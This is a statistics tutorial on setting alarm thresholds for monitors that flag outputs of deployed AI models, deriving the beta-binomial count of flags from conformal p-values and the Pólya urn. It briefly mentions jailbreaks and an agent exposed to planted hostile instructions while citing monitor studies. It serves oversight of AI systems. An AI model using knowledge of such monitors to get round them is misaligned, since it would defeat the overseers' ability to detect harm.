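# How many flagged outputs to expect in a batch: the Pólya urn and alarm thresholds for deployed AI models

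## What a batch alarm is and what it has to assume

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run monitors, which are smaller programs that examine what the model does and pick out cases for closer attention. For each output, a monitor computes a monitor score from the input, the output or the model's internal state. The score is higher when the case looks more unusual. An operator can use it to stop a single answer or to detect changes in the traffic as a whole, such as the model behaving differently or people using it for something new. To detect such changes, the operator takes a group of outputs, called a batch, counts the very high scores in it, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit called the alarm threshold.

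Suppose a monitor checked 1,000 outputs today and flagged 21. Whether that is too many depends on how many flags a normal day brings and how much normal days differ from one another. The usual calculation, one line of textbook probability, sets the alarm threshold too low. The exact distribution of the number of flags is that of the Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back along with another of the same colour.

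### From a score to a flag

A score of 0.83 means little by itself, since another monitor might put the same output at 14,000. It gets a meaning by comparison with the scores of outputs that the operator takes as normal. Those scores are the calibration sample, and n stands for their number. The conformal p-value of a new output measures how high the output ranks among them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

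*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the formula in this form, provided the score was trained without the calibration outputs. The extra 1 counts the new score, so a p-value can never be zero.

Suppose a calibration sample contains 999 scores. A new output scores 0.83, and six of the 999 are at least that high, so its p-value is (1 + 6) / (999 + 1), or 0.007. The next output scores 0.64, and 41 calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 42 / 1,000, or 0.042.

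The operator also chooses a nominal flag rate, α, and the monitor flags every output whose p-value is at most α. With α at 1%, the output that scored 0.83 is flagged and the one that scored 0.64 is not. A p-value is at most 0.01 when no more than nine calibration scores reach the new score, which means the new score is above the tenth-highest calibration score. So the operator sorts the 999 calibration scores once and uses the tenth-highest as the cutoff. The cutoff's rank, k, is α(n + 1), which here is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

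This produces flags at a rate of 1% because, if the new output comes from the same process as the calibration outputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking, and ten of those places lead to a flag. Ties can only lower the rate. This holds however the scores are distributed and however poor they are. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the extreme case of scores that are random noise, where the guarantee still holds but the result is useless. A monitor using such scores would flag 1% of normal outputs, as intended, but would also flag only 1% of abnormal ones.

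The batch in the running example has m = 1,000 outputs, for instance one day's sample. Each normal output has a 1% chance of being flagged, so the operator should expect 10 flags. This holds whether or not the flags are independent, because expected values add either way. How far the count is likely to stray from 10, however, depends heavily on whether they are independent.

### Monitors in use

Some of the clearest examples come from robotics. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored two-armed robots that handle data-centre cables under a technician's remote control. They trained a network on successful runs only to predict the robot's next camera and joint readings, and used the network's uncertainty as the score. The monitor flags a run when its highest smoothed score exceeds the 85% quantile of the scores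 from normal runs, which corresponds to an α of 15%.

Ward and colleagues had seven normal runs with which to set that threshold. By the formula above, the smallest p-value possible with seven scores is 1/8, or 12.5%, so α could not be much stricter than 15%. At that level, the monitor should have passed about 85% of new normal runs. Over 32 ways of splitting the data, it passed 87.9% on average, give or take 17 points. With other scores in place of the network's uncertainty, the average ranged from 55% to 88%. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of runs.

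In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their threshold changes during the run, and they calibrate it on successful runs with an α of 15%, 20% or 25%.

Monitors on language-model traffic have to work at much lower rates because they see many more cases. Many are probes, small classifiers that add very little computation because they read internal activations the model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, and Google has put probes of this kind into production. Kramár and colleagues choose the cutoff by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on a validation set. This method doesn't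 set a nominal flag rate, but an operator could get one by ranking the same scores against a calibration sample.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports actual rates for an Anthropic defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. With a daily batch of 1,000, that would average about 55 exchanges a day for the larger classifier and one refusal every two days. The 1% rate in the running example lies between these two rates.

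Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier versions so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, those versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%. In a million queries, that is 730 and 380 refusals instead of the expected 1,000. Users of a commercial service probably make somewhat different requests from the people in a public data set, so a count that looks low against WildChat may be normal for the service.

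Rates also depend on what the operator counts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many queries and each is another chance for a flag. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor with ten independent chances to fire on each harmless task, each with a probability of 5%, will fire at least once on 40% of harmless tasks. An operator has to decide what one item is before calibrating, and then count the same kind of item in the batch. In the running example, one item is one output.

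### One output or a whole batch

The robot monitors raise an alarm on a single run. In the running example, a language-model operator who treated every flag as an alarm would have about ten false alarms on a normal day. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this as the basic difficulty of testing at scale, because the chance of error is small for each case but the errors add up.

A stricter α would reduce false alarms, but it requires a much larger calibration sample. With 1,000 outputs a day, the operator needs an α of 0.00001 to be sure that no more than one normal day in a hundred brings a false alarm. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores, so flagging any output at that level takes at least 99,999 scores. An alarm on the count of flags can meet the same daily false-alarm limit with 999 scores, given the right threshold.

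A batch alarm is for an operator who wants to know whether something about today differs from the days in the calibration sample. It doesn't identify which outputs to look at. If 21 flags come in when 10 were expected, perhaps half of them are ordinary, but the operator can't tell which half from the count. The best-known method for picking out suspicious cases is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues apply to conformal p-values. It keeps the expected share of false ones among the selected cases below a chosen limit.

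A novel output may be harmless, because "novel" means only that it did not come from the process that produced the calibration sample. A new group of customers who write in Portuguese may produce thousands of novel outputs and no harmful ones. Harmful outputs also need not be novel. If one in 500 of the calibration outputs was harmful and nobody noticed, that rate is part of the monitor's baseline, and a batch with the same share of harmful outputs counts as normal.

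A classifier built to catch harm will also flag much that is harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many of them were benign. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Anyone counting those diversions as a sign of misuse would have seen a sharp drop even though users had not changed their behavior.

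Published rates need to be read with the same care. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues measured it on all production queries. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the refused queries were harmless.

### The usual threshold: 19 flags

For the batch with 21 flags, the usual rule treats the 1,000 outputs as independent, each with a 1% chance of being flagged. The number of flags then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Its mean is 10, its variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 3.1.

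Suppose the operator will accept a false alarm on fewer than 1% of normal days. Under the binomial distribution, 18 or more flags have a probability of 1.4%, and 19 or more have a probability of 0.7%, so the threshold, c, is 19. With one batch a day, that means two or three false alarms a year. Today's 21 flags exceed the threshold, and under the same distribution only about one normal day in 670 would have that many or more. An operator who trusts the rule should open an investigation.

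The 1% figure is correct only as an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, and the operator has drawn just one. If those 999 outputs happened to include few high scores, the tenth-highest is a low cutoff, and more than 1% of normal outputs will exceed it. Suppose the true share is 1.3%. A normal day then brings 13 flags on average, and the count reaches 19 on about 7% of normal days, ten times as often as it would if the share were 1%. If the sample happened to include many high scores, the cutoff is high, and alarms of any kind, false or real, become very rare.

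A larger batch doesn't fix this, because all 1,000 outputs are compared with the same cutoff, which may be too low for every one of them. This is why Hennhöfer and colleagues describe conformal p-values from one calibration sample as individually valid but dependent on each other. Because of this dependence, which the binomial calculation leaves out, the count varies by more than 3.1 from one pair of calibration sample and batch to the next, and the correct threshold is higher than 19. We need the exact distribution of the count to tell whether 21 flags are a cause for concern.

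Both the 1% and any correction to it assume that the normal outputs in the batch are exchangeable with the calibration sample, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. In practice, it is hard to tell when this assumption fails. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on monitors for an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that had just read text with a hostile instruction planted in it. On the test cases, one monitor had a rate of 18.7% and another had a rate of 20.0%. Gao labels the test as too thinly supported because it held 38 unsafe cases and the plan had required 40. Rates this far above the target could come from an unlucky calibration sample or from test cases that differ in kind from the calibration cases, and an operator can't tell which from the rate alone.

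## Exchangeability, and when calibration and live data have it

Write the 1,999 scores of the running example in one row, S₁ to Sₙ₊ₘ, with the 999 calibration scores first. The scores are exchangeable if the probability

P(S₁ ≤ a₁, S₂ ≤ a₂, …, Sₙ₊ₘ ≤ aₙ₊ₘ)

stays the same when the limits a₁ to aₙ₊ₘ trade places, whatever the limits are. Less formally, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) put it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the row is equally likely to appear in any order. Someone who saw the 1,999 numbers without labels would have no grounds for guessing which of them came from today.

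Exchangeability must hold for the whole row of calibration and batch outputs together, not just for each batch output taken alone with the calibration sample. Suppose a customer's script sends the same ordinary request 1,000 times a day and the model returns the same answer each time. Like any normal output, that answer has a 1% chance of being flagged, but the monitor flags either all 1,000 copies or none. The average is still 10 flags a day, but on average 99 days in 100 have none and one has 1,000. Any alarm threshold up to 1,000 flags therefore gives a false alarm on 1% of days with such traffic.

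### Independence and equal distributions

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable scores can depend on each other. For example, suppose a log has ten outputs, two of them with high scores, and we draw two at random without replacement. The second is high with probability 1/9 if the first was high and 2/9 if it was low, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable because changing their order doesn't change the probability. High then low has probability 2/10 × 8/9 = 16/90, and low then high has probability 8/10 × 2/9 = 16/90.

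Dependence can also come from a shared cause. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of scores of the form Xᵢ + Z, where the Xᵢ are independent draws from one distribution and Z is a random amount common to all the scores. Z could be the effect of a software change. If the change raised calibration and batch scores by the same amount, the scores are still exchangeable, and Z does not affect their ranking.

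This makes ranks more robust than they seem. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) simulated such scores for 1,000 normal cases, used for comparison, and 100 new cases, 90% of them normal. The aim was to pick out the novel cases while keeping the average share of false picks to at most 20%. A procedure that used the exact distribution of each single score went well over that limit when the shared part was large. The same procedure with conformal p-values stayed within the limit at every level of correlation, even though it used less information.

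Exchangeable scores must all have the same distribution, but that alone doesn't make them exchangeable. Suppose a monitor scores outputs in order of arrival, and consecutive scores are similar because the outputs come from the same conversations. Let the correlation between two scores k places apart be 0.9ᵏ. Every score can still have the same distribution, but S₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with S₂ and about 0.00003 with S₁₀₀, so swapping S₂ and S₁₀₀ changes the joint distribution. If the first 999 scores are the calibration sample and the next 1,000 are the batch, a run of high scores can fall entirely inside the batch.

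### De Finetti's theorem

In the example with Z, the scores are independent given Z. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, with scores that are independent draws from a random distribution once that distribution is known. Bruno de Finetti proved this in 1929 for sequences of zeros and ones, and Hewitt and Savage extended it in 1955.

The version for zeros and ones is the easiest to write down. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th score is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Then for any r terms that contain s ones,

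P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xᵣ = xᵣ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ʳ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

Here θ is the long-run share of scores above 0.8, and μ is the probability distribution of θ. For a fixed θ, the expression under the integral is the probability of s heads and r − s tails, in a given order, from a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ.

The theorem needs an infinite sequence. Suppose a bag holds one high and one low output, and we draw both. High-low and low-high each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But two highs never occur, so the formula requires θ² to average zero, which means θ must be 0. Two lows never occur either, which means θ must be 1, and no choice of μ can satisfy both conditions.

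Any finite system of exchangeable events is equivalent to draws without replacement from a collection whose make-up is itself random. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) credits Kendall with the proof. De Finetti's formula holds approximately if the draws are few and the collection is large. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives a bound due to Diaconis and Freedman. If r zeros and ones can be extended to an exchangeable sequence of length N, their distribution is within a distance of 4r/N of some mixture of coin tosses. For 1,999 outputs from a log of a million, the bound is about 0.008, so the formula misstates the probability of any event by less than one percentage point. For the same number from a log of 10,000, the bound is about 0.8, which is close to useless. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) explains that the general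 proof relies on comparing draws with and without replacement. The two are nearly the same for a few draws from a large log, because draws with replacement seldom pick the same output twice.

A batch alarm doesn't need the theorem, because its calculation uses only the 1,999 scores at hand. An operator needs the theorem to refer to the true share of normal outputs above a cutoff, like the 1.3% in the earlier example. That share is a property of an endless stream, so deriving it from exchangeability requires assuming that the stream is exchangeable at every length. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) equates this condition with random draws in de Finetti's sense.

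### Every ordering is equally likely

Suppose no two of the 1,999 scores are equal, and we know the set of values but not which output has which. Under exchangeability, each of the (n + m)! ways to assign the values to the outputs has probability 1/(n + m)!. This is true for any set of values, so each ordering of the ranks has the same probability even before the values are known. The distribution of the ranks therefore doesn't depend on the model, the traffic or the score.

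A small case can be worked out by hand. Let the calibration sample have three scores and the batch two, with a nominal flag rate of 25%. Then k = 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the monitor flags a new output if it scores above all three calibration scores. Rank the five scores from the highest down and write C for calibration and B for batch. There are ten possible patterns, all equally likely:

- BBCCC gives two flags.
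- BCBCC, BCCBC and BCCCB give one flag.
- The six patterns that start with C give none.

So the chance of two flags is 10%, the chance of exactly one is 30%, and the average number of flags is 0.5, or 25% of the two outputs. If the flags were independent, the chance of two would be only 25% × 25%, or 6.25%; it is higher here because the two outputs share a cutoff.

The running example works the same way but has far more patterns. The number of flags is the number of Bs ahead of the tenth C, and the Pólya urn in the next section gives its distribution without listing them. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) proves that the joint distribution of all m conformal p-values depends only on n and m. This holds because the p-values depend only on the ranks, and exchangeable scores without ties have the same rank distribution as independent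 ones. We can therefore calculate as if the scores were independent, and the answer is exact even when they aren't.

All this applies to batches in which every output is normal, as the definition of a false alarm requires. If some are novel, the ranking result can still apply to the normal ones. For this, Marandon and colleagues assume that the calibration sample and the batch's normal outputs are exchangeable given the novel outputs.

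### Ties and coarse scores

Outputs with the same score can't be ranked by it, and a coarse scale produces many ties. Suppose a language model grades each output from 1 to 10 for how unusual it looks. Of the 999 calibration outputs, four get a 10 and thirty get a 9. A new output with a 10 has a p-value of (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005, so the monitor flags it. A new output with a 9 has a p-value of (1 + 34) / 1,000 = 0.035, so the monitor doesn't flag it. Because the monitor flags only 10s, a normal batch of 1,000 produces about four flags instead of ten.

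Ties can't add false alarms, because each calibration score tied with the new output's score raises the p-value. But they can make the monitor miss outputs it should flag. If ten calibration outputs had the highest grade, 10, even a new output with that grade would have a p-value of 0.011, and the monitor would never flag anything.

The usual remedy is to add a tiny random number to every score in both the calibration sample and the batch. Kuchibhotla suggests a size such as 0.00000001 relative to the gaps between scores, to separate tied scores without reordering the others. In the example, the tenth-highest calibration score is then the sixth-highest of the thirty 9s. A new 10 still gets a flag, and a new 9 gets one with probability 6/31, or about 19%. Since roughly 0.4% of outputs score 10 and 3% score 9, the flag rate is about 0.4% + 0.19 × 3%, close to the intended 1%.

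The drawback is that two outputs with the same grade may get different results. This would be hard to defend if a flag blocked a customer's answer, but it does little harm in a count. A finer score would be better, because random numbers restore the flag rate but don't help the operator identify which of the 9s are really unusual.

### Exchangeability by design

The surest way to get exchangeable scores is to shuffle. Suppose an operator draws 1,999 outputs at random from June's log, then randomly assigns 999 of them to the calibration sample and the other 1,000 to a mock batch. The scores are exchangeable whatever the log contains, including long conversations, repeated requests or a steady drift over the month, because chance alone determines which outputs go into which group. Such mock batches are a good test of the monitoring software. If the operator repeats the split thousands of times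 and the alarm goes off more often than the theory allows, there is an error in the code or the arithmetic.

Random assignment can do the same for live traffic when the operator wants to know the effect of a change. Before releasing a new version of the model, the operator could send 999 of today's requests, chosen at random, to the old version and 1,000 to the new one. If the new version makes no difference to the scores, all 1,999 scores are exchangeable by design, even if today's traffic is very unusual. This is the logic of a randomised experiment, and Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the permutation tests behind it at least as far back as R. A. Fisher. The method works only if the requests don't influence each other. For a chatbot, that probably means assigning whole conversations and giving each one a single score.

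### Scores that learn from the data

So far the score has been a fixed rule. If we instead learn it from the outputs it will later rank, whether exchangeability still holds depends on how we learn it.

AdaDetect, a method by Marandon and colleagues, learns its score from the calibration sample and the batch together. It sets aside part of the normal data and pools the rest, the calibration sample, with the batch under a single label. A classifier then learns to tell the set-aside data from the pool, and an output's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the pool. Novel outputs occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them high scores. One demonstration used the method to look for handwritten 9s among 4s.

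The scores stay exchangeable because the classifier gets no information about which pooled outputs are from the batch. Swapping a calibration output with a normal batch output leaves the pool, and therefore the classifier, unchanged, so the two outputs just swap scores. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) extends the idea to several models, each trained on such an unordered pool. The scores are no longer independent, since each depends on the whole pool, which is why Gazin and colleagues wanted a result that needs only exchangeability. The operator must retrain for every batch, and the cutoff changes each time. The training must also not depend on the order of the data. Neural networks usually learn from examples in sequence, so the operator should shuffle the pool first.

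Tuning the score on the calibration sample alone breaks the symmetry. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a model tends to fit its own training data too well, so a new output looks worse by comparison even when it is normal. In an extreme case, the score is the distance from an output to the nearest calibration output. Each calibration output is at distance zero from itself, so all 999 calibration scores are zero. Any new output that isn't an exact copy of one has a positive score and a p-value of 1/1,000, so the monitor flags nearly the whole batch every day.

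Milder tuning disturbs exchangeability less, though Kuchibhotla shows that even subtracting the average of the earlier observations from every observation, old and new, generally destroys it. With 999 independent earlier observations of variance σ², the subtraction leaves the old ones with variance 0.999σ² and the new one with 1.001σ², a difference that hardly matters. With nine earlier observations, the variances are 0.89σ² and 1.11σ². A large network can fit far more than one average, so 999 outputs may be too few to keep the effect small.

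The standard protection is to train the score on separate data. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, it is enough for the training data to be independent of the calibration and batch data, or for all three sets together to be exchangeable. Choosing among several finished monitors is also a form of tuning, so it should be done on the separate data rather than the calibration sample.

### Benchmark prompts and future traffic

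Calibrating on a benchmark, a curated set of test prompts, breaks exchangeability, even though the prompts are clean and already checked. Benchmark prompts tend to be short and self-contained, while users paste in whole documents and come back to a conversation after an hour, so benchmark scores and live scores have different distributions. If the benchmark is tamer than live traffic, the cutoff is too low and causes too many false alarms, while a benchmark of deliberately strange prompts makes the cutoff too high, and the alarm may not go off when it should. Using a larger benchmark only estimates the wrong cutoff more precisely. Even WildChat, which contains real conversations, gave refusal rates that did not carry over to Anthropic's production traffic.

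Last month's log is a much better source because it comes from the same service, but whether it is good enough has to be tested empirically. Scores in a random sample from June are exchangeable with each other, as are scores in a random sample from today. The definition also requires a June score to be interchangeable with one from today, and random sampling within each period doesn't ensure that. Today may have its own Z, such as a school holiday or a news event that affects every conversation. Even if such days are a normal part of the traffic, outputs from one day resemble each other more than outputs from a whole month do. A later section quantifies the effect.

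The operator can check the exchangeability assumption against past records, for example by calibrating on May and counting the flags on each day of June. A bad result refutes the assumption for that period. A good result is some evidence that the service is steady, but the scores could still change after a product launch in July. Random sampling can make past scores exchangeable with each other, but it can't include outputs that don't exist yet, so the operator has to assume that future scores are exchangeable with past ones.

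## The Pólya urn that generates the ranks of new outputs

Mark the n calibration scores on a line. They cut it into n + 1 gaps: one above the highest score, one below the lowest, and the rest in between. Number the gaps from the top. An output that lands in gap j has j − 1 calibration scores above it, so its conformal p-value is j/(n + 1), and the monitor flags it if j is at most k. Knowing the p-values of a batch is therefore the same as knowing which gap each output fell into. (As before, assume that no two scores are equal.)

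Suppose there are two calibration scores, 0.40 and 0.70, and so three gaps. Under exchangeability, the first new output is equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three scores, so each gap has probability 1/3. Say it scores 0.85 and lands in the top gap. The second output can then score above 0.85, between 0.70 and 0.85, between 0.40 and 0.70, or below 0.40. Each range has probability 1/4, because any ordering of the first three scores extends to four equally likely orderings of all four. Two of these ranges lie in the original top gap, so the second output lands there with probability 2/4, and in the middle and bottom gaps with probability 1/4 each.

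A Pólya urn produces the same probabilities. Start with one red, one white and one blue ball. Draw a ball, say the red one, and put it back with another red ball. The urn now holds four balls, two of them red. Likewise, each new score splits the gap it lands in and so adds one place there. For n calibration scores, the urn starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours. If Mⱼ of the first i outputs fell in gap j, then

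P(next output falls in gap j) = (1 + Mⱼ) / (n + 1 + i)

In the running example, the top gap starts with a probability of 1/1,000. If the first output lands there, the probability for the second rises to 2/1,001, nearly double. The batch size m does not appear in the rule, so the draws for a batch of 1,000 follow the same process as the first 1,000 draws for a batch of a million.

Gaps tend to be wide where scores are rare. On average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, the effects of width and rarity cancel exactly, so a wide gap is no more likely to contain the next score than a narrow one. In any one sample they don't cancel exactly, and some gaps hold a larger share of normal outputs than others. The urn's dependence between outputs comes from these unequal shares.

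### The probability of a whole batch

To get the probability of a full sequence of gaps, multiply the probabilities of the single steps. The denominators are n + 1, n + 2 and so on up to n + m, and their product is (n + m)!/n!. The numerators for gap j are 1 the first time an output lands there, 2 the second time, and so on up to Mⱼ, where Mⱼ now counts the whole batch. Their product is Mⱼ!. So

P(a given sequence of gaps) = M₁! × M₂! × … × Mₙ₊₁! × n! / (n + m)!

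The probability of a sequence depends only on how many outputs fall in each gap, not on their order. With two calibration scores, the sequence top, top, middle has probability 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/30, and top, middle, top has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5, which is also 1/30. A sequence that puts all m outputs in one gap is m! times as likely as one that puts them in m different gaps.

Usually an operator cares less about the sequence than about the histogram, meaning the number of outputs in each gap. A histogram with counts M₁ to Mₙ₊₁ can arise in m!/(M₁! × … × Mₙ₊₁!) different orders. Multiply this by the probability of one order and all the factorials of the counts cancel:

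P(a given histogram) = n! m! / (n + m)!

The result doesn't depend on the counts, so every histogram is equally likely. The histograms are the previous section's patterns of Cs and Bs, written as numbers.

The case of two calibration scores and a batch of two is small enough to list completely:

| Outputs in the top, middle and bottom gaps | Possible orders | Probability under the urn | Probability if outputs were independent |
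|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 2/9 |

Both outputs land in the top gap with probability 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6, which is 1.5 times the 1/9 expected if they were independent. The probability that they land together in any of the gaps is 1/2, compared with 1/3 under independence.

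In the running example, the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 gaps and the batch has 1,000 outputs. Under the urn, a perfectly even batch, with one output in each gap, is exactly as likely as a batch in which all 1,000 outputs rank above every calibration score. Each has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. If the outputs were independent, the even batch would be 1,000! times as likely as the other. Getting 1,000 flags is still unrealistic under the urn, because vastly more histograms have around ten outputs in the first ten gaps than have all 1,000 there.

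### Where the dependence comes from

Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a model of contagion. In an epidemic, each case makes further cases more likely, just as each red ball drawn from the urn makes further red balls more likely. The derivation above doesn't require flagged outputs to influence each other, for example through one user copying another's prompt. It holds for outputs from 1,000 strangers whose requests are unrelated.

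The dependence between flags comes from their shared cutoff, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) notes that it would remain even if all the data were independent. If the scores were independent and the operator drew a fresh calibration sample of 999 for each output, each flag would have its own cutoff. The flags would then be independent, and their number would follow the binomial distribution exactly, but a batch of 1,000 outputs would require 999,000 calibration scores.

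Suppose there are two calibration scores, and let V be the true share of normal outputs that score above the higher one. V varies from one calibration sample to another, with an average of 1/3. For a given sample, two independent normal outputs both land in this top gap with probability V². The average of V² is 1/6, which is more than the square of the average, 1/9. The difference, 1/18, is the variance of V, so the extra chance that both outputs land in the top gap comes entirely from not knowing how much of the normal traffic lies there.

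The same reasoning explains why one output changes the odds for the next. Learning that the first output beat both calibration scores is evidence that those scores were low, which makes the second output more likely to beat them too. The first output's score doesn't change the second output itself. Contagion and an unknown shared rate can produce exactly the same distribution of counts, so nobody can tell from a single count which one produced it.

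The extreme case is a calibration sample with one score, which creates two gaps. α then has to be 50% for the monitor to flag anything without flagging everything. All histograms of a batch of 1,000 outputs over the two gaps are equally likely, so every number of flags from 0 to 1,000 has probability 1/1,001. If the flags were independent, the count would almost always be between 450 and 550.

A bigger batch doesn't make the flagged share more predictable. Even with a million outputs, there is about a 10% chance that the monitor flags fewer than 10% of them, and about a 10% chance that it flags more than 90%. As the batch grows, the flagged share approaches the true share of normal outputs above that single calibration score. But that true share could be anything from 0 to 1, and adding outputs only makes the estimate of it more precise. As Gazin and colleagues note, the histogram becomes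 reliably even only when the calibration sample and the batch both grow.

### Two colours: flagged and not flagged

For a batch alarm, an operator needs to know only whether each output landed in one of the first k gaps. So paint the balls of the first k colours red and all the others white. The urn then starts with k red balls and n + 1 − k white ones. Drawing any red ball still adds one red ball, so this is again a Pólya urn, and its rule needs only the number of flags so far:

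P(next output is flagged | s flags among the first i) = (k + s) / (n + 1 + i)

The urn gives the same probabilities as counting patterns did in the previous section's small case. With three calibration scores and an α of 25%, the urn starts with one red ball and three white. The probability of two flags in a row is 1/4 × 2/5 = 10%, and the probability of exactly one flag is 1/4 × 3/5 + 3/4 × 1/5 = 30%.

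In the running example, the urn starts with 10 red balls and 990 white, so the first output has a 1% chance of being flagged. If it is flagged, the chance for the second output is 11/1,001, or 1.10%; if not, it is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. Each draw changes the chance only slightly, but a whole batch can change it much more. After today's batch of 1,000 with 21 flags, the urn holds 31 red balls out of 2,000. If today was a normal day and the outputs are exchangeable, the next output has a 1.55% chance of being flagged. After a batch with no flags, that chance would be 0.5%.

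These figures describe how the operator's expectations should move if nothing has changed. The 21 flags suggest that the cutoff may be too low. The only other explanation possible under the urn model is luck, because exchangeability rules out a change in today's traffic. An alarm threshold has to be set at the point where luck and a low cutoff together become too unlikely to accept.

To find the probability of s flags in a batch of m, multiply the steps for one order and then multiply by the number of orders:

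P(s flags) = [m! / (s! (m − s)!)] × [k(k + 1)…(k + s − 1)] × [(n + 1 − k)(n + 2 − k)…(n − k + m − s)] / [(n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + m)]

This is the beta-binomial distribution, which describes a count of successes when the success probability is drawn from a beta distribution. It replaces the binomial distribution that gives the usual threshold of 19.

The number of red balls is α(n + 1), rounded down if it isn't a whole number. With 999 calibration scores and an α of 1.25%, α(n + 1) is 12.5. The p-values come only in steps of 0.001, so the monitor flags those up to 0.012, and the urn starts with 12 red balls.

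Other ways of painting answer other questions. Suppose an operator wants to know how long it will take until some output beats every calibration score. Paint only the top gap red, which leaves one red ball and n white. The chance that none of the first N outputs lands in the top gap is

n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (n + N − 1)/(n + N) = n/(n + N)

since everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. With 999 calibration scores, a batch of 1,000 has no such record with probability 999/1,999, or about 50%. Independent chances of 1 in 1,000 would make it 37%.

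Wilks's *Recurrence of Extreme Observations* derives this waiting time without the urn. To have a 95% chance of exceeding the highest of n observations, one must be prepared to collect up to 19n more. With 999 calibration scores, that is 18,981 outputs, whereas about 3,000 would be enough under independence. The average waiting time is infinite because the highest calibration score may be so extreme that almost no later score will exceed it. The tenth-highest score is much less likely to be that extreme. With that score as the threshold, Wilks's results imply that the first flag in the running example arrives after 111 outputs on average, compared with 100 if the flags were independent.

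### Urns with any set of colours

Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, extended the urn so that the colours can form any set, even all the points on a line. No urn can hold a ball for each of infinitely many colours, so they replaced the number of balls with a weight. Let μ(B) be the starting weight of a set of colours B, and let μ(X) be the total weight of all colours. The first draw falls in B with probability μ(B)/μ(X). Each draw then adds a weight of 1 to the colour drawn, so after i draws,

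P(next draw falls in B) = (μ(B) + number of earlier draws in B) / (μ(X) + i)

Suppose a total weight of 2 is spread evenly over the points between 0 and 1, where each point is a colour. No single point has any weight at first, so the first draw is always a new colour. That colour then has a weight of 1 out of 3, so the second draw repeats it with probability 1/3 and otherwise brings another new colour. Repeats are therefore common even though there are infinitely many colours.

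The urn for ranks is a special case in which the colours are the n + 1 possible p-values, 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. Each has a starting weight of 1, for a total of n + 1. With B as the single label j/(n + 1), the formula becomes (1 + Mⱼ)/(n + 1 + i), the rule from the start of this section. A large calibration sample is useful because it makes the starting total large, so early outputs have far less effect on later ones. The first draw adds 1 to a total of 3 when there are two calibration scores, and 1 to a total of 1,000 when there are 999.

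Blackwell and MacQueen also observe that repainting the balls by any rule that assigns new colours to old ones produces another urn of the same kind. An operator could use three colours, for instance by flagging p-values up to 1%, logging those above 1% and up to 5% for a weekly review, and ignoring the rest. The urn then starts with 10, 40 and 950 balls of these colours and gives the joint distribution of the three counts.

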